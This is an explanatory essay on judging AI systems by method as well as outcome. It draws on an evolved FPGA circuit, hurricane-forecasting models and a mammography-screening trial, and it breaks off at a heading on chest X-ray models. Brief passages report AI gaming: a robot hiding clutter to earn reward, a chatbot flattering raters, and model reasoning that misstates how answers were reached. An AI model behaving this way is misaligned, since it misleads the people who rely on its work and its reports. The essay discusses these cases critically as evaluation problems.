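# When How an AI Does a Task Matters, and Not Only the Result

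## Results, methods and what a record of success can show

People can judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its results, such as the games it wins or the error in its forecasts, or by how it reaches them. Results are enough for judging most tools, but AI is harder to judge by results alone because systems that learn by trial and error often succeed by methods that experts would not use and may not recognise. The question of when the method matters comes up in hurricane forecasting, breast-cancer screening, Go and chess, games played in partnership with people, mathematical proof, the training of models on mathematics, software repair, the work of AI agents, and decisions about people.

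### A circuit nobody designed

In an early experiment in electronics at the University of Sussex, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip, as he reported in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). A genetic algorithm scores a set of candidate solutions, breeds new ones from the better scorers with random changes, and repeats. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has small logic cells that software can rewire at any time. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells for the simple task of holding the output at a steady five volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and at zero for the other.

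The task would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times shorter than the periods the circuit had to tell apart. Many people thought it could not work.

Fifty random configurations went onto the real chip one after another. Each received ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each of the two tones in shuffled order, and was scored on how much its average output voltage differed between them. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring of the better scorers filled the other 49 places. None of the first fifty could tell the tones apart. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

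Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked by freezing cells at a constant value and checking whether performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet freezing them reduced performance, in one case severely. Thompson suggested interference through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells, but could not tell which. Later analysis ruled out most other candidates but did not explain the core of the timing mechanism.

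Thompson next loaded the same configuration onto a different 100-cell region of the same chip, and the circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. The loss was small and easy to repair, but the circuit had clearly come to depend on the particular patch of silicon where it evolved.

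Other evolved circuits have transferred less well to new chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and copied it to three more of the same make and model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. An oscillator that the same researchers built by hand also varied between chips, but only from about 9.4 to 9.9 MHz. Three chips is a small sample, and the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its original chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), however, describes a successful replication of the tone experiment on current hardware.

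### Outcome and manner

The *outcome* of a task is the result that someone can observe or score, here the right voltage for each tone. The *manner* is how the system reached that result: the steps, the evidence it relied on, the means it used and the form of the solution. Thompson's algorithm selected circuits by outcome alone. No one could have predicted the trouble with moving the circuit from 5,000 generations of scores, because every score came from the same hundred cells.

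*Outcome-only evaluation* means judging a system by its results without examining how it reached them. Engineers call one version black-box testing, which Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes as giving a program inputs and checking its outputs without looking at its internal structure.

Two solutions can produce the same result by different methods. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford, in which two students pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. Although their marks are the same, we should expect different things of them in next year's course.

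The same thing happens inside neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. Some of the networks used a known procedure. Others used one that nobody had described before, and small changes to the training set-up were enough to change which procedure a network used. The new procedure was an *unfamiliar method*, a way of solving a task that competent people in the field would not use or at first recognise. It was less intuitive than the known one, but the researchers were able to work it out.

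Unfamiliarity alone is weak evidence of a fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some of the behaviours are real discoveries, and others exploit a badly written objective. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process of optimisation produces both.

The ability to tell a discovery from an exploit depends partly on *checkability*, which is how reliably and easily a person or program can tell whether a piece of work is right. *Legibility* is how easily a person can follow a solution as it is written or performed. People often treat the two as the same. For instance, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) treats outputs as legible when people accept correct ones and are not fooled by wrong ones that look similar, which is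 a standard for checking as much as for reading.

Work can be easy to check but hard to understand, though, or the reverse. Thompson's circuit can be checked by playing it the tones and watching the output, but how it works is very hard to understand. The claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes a minute to confirm, however strange the route that led to it. An essay on the price of copper ten years from now may be easy to follow, but nobody can tell today whether it is right. Clear writing can even make checking worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept answers that were convincingly wrong.

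An explanation may also be clear and reach the correct answer without being a *faithful account*, a description of the method the system actually used. The student who cheated, for example, could write out a good derivation afterwards.

*Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with how dependable the system is on the case at hand. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone, which should have stayed at zero, began jumping briefly to five volts. Calibrated trust in this circuit would be high near 31 °C, the middle of the range it evolved in, and lower at 43 °C or 23.5 °C. Outcome tests revealed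 the weakness, but someone had to think of heating and cooling the chip. The reason to try this comes from how the circuit works. It has no clock, so its only time reference is the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with heat.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, each independent of the rest. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

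(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and it is a good approximation once n passes 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication.

After 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The exact formula gives almost the same answer. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as enough to bound the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The bound is a ceiling, not an estimate, so the true rate could be zero or 0.9%. The clean record excludes only rates above 1%, because a system that failed that often would have failed at least once in 300 trials at least 95% of the time.

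For a target of one failure in 100,000, the same calculation requires 300,000 trials without a failure. Running only 300 trials is almost no help, because a system that fails once in 1,000 cases, a hundred times the target rate, would still pass all 300 about 74% of the time.

Clean records still have value, but Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that how much depends on how common the failure is. Kaur's example is a test of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A test of ordinary size is therefore enough for common failures, but Kaur finds that no feasible number of passive tests is enough for very rare ones.

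This arithmetic assumes independent trials. If 300 test questions are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, and a system that fails one wording fails all ten, then there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound is back to nearly 10%.

The 3/n bound also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. It doesn't account for a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets later. The light bulb beside Thompson's chip was one such shift, and the move to new cells was another. A system is most vulnerable to these shifts when it has learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives right answers in the tested cases for a reason unrelated to the task. For example, a pupil who has noticed that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct will do well until a different teacher writes the test. More tests by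 the first teacher would lower the bound without revealing that the pupil relies on the length of the options.

### Where outcome measures fall short

Someone also has to decide what counts as success. An outcome measure may be a stand-in for the result people want, arrive too late to help, concern failures too rare to count, or leave out side effects.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a home robot whose designer wants a tidy house but rewards it for how little clutter is visible. The robot can earn full reward by hiding things under the table or in the wrong cupboard. Thompson ran into a small version of this problem. Without carefully chosen correction factors in the scoring formula, a useless circuit that connected the input to the output earned a little credit, and evolution got stuck there. Medical researchers have long worried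 about proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints, and Kaur borrows their rule that a proxy supports claims about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population where people will rely on it.

Even the right measure can miss a problem that appears after the test ends. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A six-week trial cannot detect an injury that takes two years to appear. Similarly, some electronic circuits run normally for a long time and then switch abruptly into another mode, which a test of ten half-second tones would miss.

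Some failures are too rare and too harmful to wait for. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. Fixing each bug as it appeared during testing was also impractical, because on the data they examined, finding the last bug that mattered would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

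Side effects can also go unreported because nobody measured them, just as an exam mark doesn't record whether the student cheated. The guide to adverse effects tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, because a trial that never checked liver function will report no liver damage.

### Finding out how a system works

When the result leaves a question open, we can learn how the system did the task from three sources: its own account, a record of its actions, and inspection of its internals.

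A system's own account of how it did a task is the easiest evidence to get and, with language models, usually the easiest to read. But *GroundEval* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools), starts from the finding that a model's written reasoning does not always represent how it reached its answer. It therefore ignores the reasoning and scores only what an outside observer can see the agent do.

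A record of actions is harder to fake. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of AI agents as designers of computer hardware, logs every tool call, simulator reading, file change and build result, along with the time of each step. It does this because an agent that analyses the workload, runs experiments and revises its design on the evidence can earn the same final score as one that skips all that and submits a finished design. Even with a complete log, people may still not understand why an agent acted as it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates auditability, whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, whether they can understand them.

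Reading the log doesn't always help. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether a language model's rating of an agent's work predicted anything useful once the evaluator already knew the outcome and the cost. Ratings from four smaller models added no detectable information, but ratings from one larger model that read the same logs did.

Inspecting an AI system's internals can show how it does a task when its behaviour can't. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small networks that compute exactly the same function, so no input-output test can tell them apart. Noisy recordings from one internal unit give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. But real systems are far larger, and full explanations of them are scarce.

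A partial explanation can be enough, however, if it answers the question at hand. Thompson's circuit still has no complete explanation, but probing it gave an answer to engineers who wanted to know whether it might suddenly malfunction after months of working well. Each time the input goes high, the whole circuit returns to the same fixed state within a few tens of nanoseconds, so problems are very unlikely to build up over time.

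## Hurricane forecasts: judging a model by the weather that followed

Hurricane forecasting is one of the clearest cases for judging an AI system by its results. The model that predicted storm tracks most accurately in 2025 and 2026 works in a way its developers do not fully understand. Forecasters use it anyway, because they can check each forecast against the real storm within days.

### Equations and examples

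Meteorologists forecast a hurricane's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its highest sustained wind speed). For decades they relied mainly on physics-based models, programs that calculate future weather from the laws governing air, heat and water.

A physics-based model starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment that blends recent observations with the previous forecast. The model stores wind, temperature, pressure and humidity values for each cell of a three-dimensional grid. In the global model covered by the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, the cells measured about 16 by 10 km at the equator and formed 70 layers. The model uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the end of the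 forecast. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thunderstorm.

A forecaster who doubts the result can look for its cause. If the storm turns north in the model because an area of high pressure has weakened, the forecaster can check observations to see whether that area really is weakening.

These models are limited by a trade-off between the area they cover and the detail they capture. Winds across a whole ocean steer a hurricane, but its strength depends heavily on what happens near its core. Global models capture the steering winds, but their grid cells are too coarse to capture the core. Regional models have much finer cells and predict intensity better, but they predict the hurricane's track less accurately.

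*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which does both jobs without solving any equations of motion. It is a neural network with about 180 million adjustable numbers. It takes in two analyses, six hours apart, on a grid with points about 28 km apart. In a single pass, it predicts 84 weather variables at every grid point six hours later. That prediction becomes the newest input for the next pass, and 60 passes make a 15-day forecast.

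At each step the network also gives every grid point a score for how likely a cyclone's centre is to be there, and predicts the cyclone's wind speed and size. A short conventional program joins the high-scoring points into a track. To produce a range of possible futures, known as an ensemble, the developers feed in 32 random numbers at each step, which slightly alter the network's calculation. They also train four copies of the network separately and use each equally.

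The network's numbers were set by having it predict past weather again and again, with an algorithm adjusting them each time to reduce the error. It trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather analyses covering four decades, and on only about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own".

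This method is unfamiliar to forecasters, but its intermediate steps are weather maps that any meteorologist can read. Nobody can explain, however, why one map leads to the next. The model's success on intensity is especially surprising because meteorologists had long thought that good intensity forecasts needed a very fine grid. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls the accuracy at this resolution an open research question, and even a smaller version of the model with grid points 111 km apart performs well.

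The model still depends on physics indirectly. Physics-based models helped produce the analyses it was trained on, and it needs a new analysis to start each forecast.

### How forecasters keep score

Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. Intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds, usually in knots. Forecasters average both errors separately for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), because predicting five days ahead is much harder than predicting one.

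An ensemble needs a different score, since it gives many answers at once. Alet and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is what happened, and x and x′ are predictions from the ensemble. The first term is the average error, and the second reduces the score when members disagree. Lower scores are better. Suppose the real wind speed is 100 knots. An ensemble whose members all predict 90 scores 10. If half predict 90 and half predict 110, the score is 5. But if half predict 60 and half predict 140, the score is 20. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by giving the true probabilities, and does worse by being overconfident or vague.

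The weather that follows a forecast is unusually good evidence of how well a model works. It arrives within days, and there is a lot of it. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) counts 347 official forecasts for the 2024 Atlantic season alone. The model also cannot influence the weather, whereas a chatbot can win a good rating by flattering the person who rates it. After each storm, specialists at the center review the data and write a detailed report, as *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) describes.

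The scores have weaknesses too. Forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so 347 forecasts amount to far fewer than 347 independent trials, and the 3/n bound would be much looser than 3/347. The scores also depend on which forecasts are compared. Evaluators usually count a case only when every model predicted that a storm would exist. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee objected that this favours cautious models, which could miss many storms and forecast the remaining few very well. The referee asked for each model's hit rate as well.

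### The model's record

Alet and colleagues chose the model's design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. For each test year they retrained it only on data from earlier years, so the test storms were not in its training data. Five days ahead, its average track error in 2023 and 2024 was 230 km. The leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had an average error of 370 km at five days and exceeded 230 km after about 3.75 days. The new model therefore gives about 30 hours of extra warning at the same accuracy.

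Its three-day intensity forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution US hurricane model. Part of that gap may come from comparing an ensemble average with a single forecast such as the one from HAFS. Averaging cancels out noise, which gives the ensemble a systematic advantage, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's *Supplementary Information* (2026).

The model has also done well on storms that had not yet happened when it made its forecasts. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, it beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). It only matched the official forecasts on intensity, where HCCA, an aid that combines several models and corrects their biases, did better than both. The figures come from Franklin, who also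 co-authored the *Nature* paper by Alet and colleagues. That matters less because the forecasts and storm positions are public, so anyone can redo the calculation.

Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that physics-based models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that the main physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late, while DeepMind's model predicted the timing to within a few hours, three days ahead. Meteorologists could follow how the physics-based models worked, but those models were still wrong about where people needed to prepare. One storm is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits the season's averages.

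Learned models can also fail badly. Lowry notes that the European Centre's own AI model forecast tracks well in 2025 but was worse on intensity than a simple guess from past averages. The likely reason is that it learned only from analyses on a coarse grid, which smooth out a hurricane's strongest winds, so its storms were too weak. DeepMind's developers avoided this by adding the separate storm records to the training data. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction the European Centre has since built, which cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. Forecast scores were enough to reveal the fault, but fixing it took some knowledge of how the models learn.

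### What human forecasters still do

The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of its *consensus aids*, which average several models. Dan Brown, who heads operations there, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models best capture a given storm and blend them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

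Blending works best when models make different mistakes. Alet and colleagues found that their model's errors often correlated less with those of physics-based models than those models' errors did with one another. Adding it to the center's usual track consensus reduced error by 28% on average. For intensity the gain was 6%, and the best blend gave the new model only 42% of the weight, so the older models were still useful. A model that uses an unfamiliar method can improve a blend because it is less likely to be wrong at the same time as the others.

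Forecasters also depart from the best model on purpose. When a model's track suddenly shifts, they usually move the official forecast part of the way and wait to see whether the next runs confirm the change. Lowry explains that the center gives up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady, because officials who must order an evacuation cannot act on one that swings back and forth every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than any competitor, but at first its predicted track jumped around far more than the official forecast.

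So the 30% gap in track error is not purely a gap in skill. Track error is a proxy for how useful a warning is, and it doesn't measure how steady the forecasts are. Steadiness is also an outcome, so the center could score it without understanding the network, by measuring how far each forecast moves from the last.

It is harder to tell when the specialists' own judgement improves on the model. In its review of 2025, the National Hurricane Center found that official forecasts predicted rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day, better than the models did. The official track forecast made four days before Hurricane Melissa's landfall in Jamaica that year was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's model was about as good or slightly better. But the forecasters had already seen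 its output, so the official record cannot show how they would have done without it.

The ensemble can help forecasters decide how far to trust the model on a particular day. The error should be small when its members agree closely and large when they spread out. Alet and colleagues compared the spread with the actual errors and found a close match for track, but the model was slightly overconfident on intensity. This comparison lets forecasters calibrate their trust from outcomes alone, but that trust is reliable only for storms like those in the test.

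### Storms missing from the training data

A physics-based model can calculate a very strong hurricane without examples of one, because the same equations apply to weak and strong storms, but a learned model might need examples. If it does, its good record could hide a weakness to distribution shift, with poor forecasts for the very strong storms that do the most damage.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier learned weather model. For one version, they used data with every storm from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed all storms of Category 3 or above, the three strongest classes on the five-point hurricane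 scale. For others, they removed those storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then had every version forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately because it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions trained without strong storms in a single ocean showed some skill at forecasting them there, so they had carried over what they learned from other oceans. All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so their everyday scores gave no reason to prefer one to another.

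Other kinds of rare weather have caused similar trouble. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the European Centre's physics-based model was more accurate than several learned models on record heat, cold and wind.

Newer models may be less fragile. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them, including one from the same DeepMind line as WeatherNext Cyclones, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that run operationally improved on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe. Alet and colleagues also argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. But they split their training and test data by year, not by storm strength, so their model had trained on decades of Category 5 storms.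 Its record is therefore good evidence of how well it will forecast the next strong hurricane, but much weaker evidence of how well it would forecast one stronger than any in the archive.

All of these tests measure outcomes, including the withheld-storm experiment, which tested FourCastNet's forecasts and not its internal workings. But the researchers knew to run this harder test because they had a suspicion about how the model worked. The result also supports a conclusion about how it worked, namely that it had not learned a rule that holds for storms of every strength.

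### Does a learned model respect physics?

Another kind of test checks whether a forecast makes physical sense, whether or not it was accurate. For example, lower pressure at a hurricane's centre is closely linked to stronger winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tests for this link, among other things. A model that got each value roughly right on average but paired them wrongly would predict storms that could not exist.

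One of the referees for the *Nature* paper worried that WeatherNext Cyclones could be well calibrated at each point and still get the relationships between places and variables wrong, because its training mostly scores each value at each place separately. The referee asked for tests of those relationships and of whether long forecasts stay realistic. Alet and colleagues added tests of the relationships, and the referee was mostly satisfied. Another referee noted that some of the added tests were indirect, because they scored quantities calculated from several variables instead of measuring the relationships directly.

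Some physical rules hold in the final forecast only because the developers impose them afterwards. The program that extracts storm tracks clips negative values and keeps the area of hurricane-force winds from being wider than the area of weaker winds around it. A physically sensible final forecast therefore does not prove that the network learned those rules.

Selz and Craig came closer to testing how a model makes its forecasts in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023). In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. When Selz and Craig made tiny changes to a learned model's starting conditions, the differences between its forecasts did not show this rapid early growth. With larger changes, about the size of the uncertainty in real analyses, the model behaved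 much more like a physics-based one. Ordinary forecast scores would not reveal the fault, because real forecasts always start with that larger uncertainty. Researchers still disagree about how much it matters, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate models.

How a model produces tomorrow's forecast hardly matters, since the forecast can be checked against the weather that follows. It matters more when people use weather models to study storms that never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their altered version, the storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did before it hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Engineers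 and insurers could use such storms to plan for disasters worse than any on record. Because these storms can't be checked against observations, their value depends on whether the model gets the physics right.

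## Mammogram screening: an unexplained reader tested in a trial

Breast-cancer screening is harder to judge by results than hurricane forecasting because the right answer comes slowly, if at all. When a radiologist judges a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) to be clear, nobody takes a tissue sample to check. A missed cancer is discovered only if the woman develops symptoms or a later screening finds it. Researchers in Sweden therefore tested an AI reader, whose scores nobody can fully explain, much as they would test a new drug. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without the AI, then followed them for two years.

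### How the MASAI trial worked

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Two readings find somewhat more cancers than one, but they take a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second radiologist.

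*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which ran at four sites in Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022. Every woman due for screening, in Sweden mostly those aged 40 to 74, could take part, and only 172 of 106,106 opted out. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

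The AI was a commercial neural network called Transpara. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including old scans on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, it could mark suspicious spots, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the scan without them.

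The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, so the trial tested radiologists and software working together. Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the risk score from the start, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew to be high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms on the rest.

### What the trial found

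*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final result on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

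| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, because these tend to be more aggressive and screening is meant to catch them early. The researchers had decided in advance that a rate up to 20% higher would be acceptable given the work saved. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is below the 20% limit, so the AI met the standard. But the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference between 82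 and 93 cases could easily be chance. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is stronger than the evidence.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The increase is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity but exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The trial did not measure deaths.

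The risk scores sorted women well. Among the first 80,000 participants, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 scans that scored 10 and one in about 5,000 that scored 7 or below. The true difference is probably smaller, because only one radiologist read the low-scoring scans and could have missed more cancers. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers.

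The trial used one version of one AI system, one make of scanner and one group of mostly experienced radiologists. Its results are strong evidence for that combination but weaker evidence for others.

### When the AI is wrong

The MASAI design relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes those mistakes harder to catch.

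The trial's radiologists did not obey the software automatically. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But experiments suggest that noticing a cancer the software has missed is harder than dismissing a false alarm.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study didn't compare reading with and without AI, so it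 can't show exactly how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with AI to unaided reading. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on those cases.

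Wrong marks on healthy breasts had a different effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, up from 21% without it. On one normal scan described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the AI. The software had marked three spots on that scan, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured readers.

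The drop to 39% may overstate the risk in real screening, because the researchers chose the 60 cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them. In MASAI, screening found cancer in about six women per 1,000, and most of those cancers had high risk scores. Radiologists reading a test set also know that no patient's health depends on their answer.

AI support can improve accuracy overall even if its mistakes are harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift in attention helps when the AI has marked the right place but hurts when it has missed the cancer. MASAI's totals include both effects, which is a good reason to trust the trial over tests of the software alone.

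The balance could still change after the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. Experience may partly protect them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false marks on brain scans cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers. If AI takes over much of the routine reading, though, new radiologists may have fewer chances to gain that experience.

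### Do explanations help?

Showing radiologists why the AI suspects cancer might help them spot its mistakes. The usual method is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output.

The evidence that explanations improve clinicians' performance is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map to explain the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in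 two. In some studies, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as good explanations should.

Pointing to a location can be useful even if it explains very little. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists deliberately wrong results on some chest X-rays. The wrong results caused more errors, but the effect was weaker when a box showed the region in question, and also when the radiologists believed that the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file. Radiologists may therefore feel pressure to agree with an AI partly because they would have to justify disagreement later, and a better heat map would not remove that pressure.

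Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before looking at the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he warns that a heat map shows where the model found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

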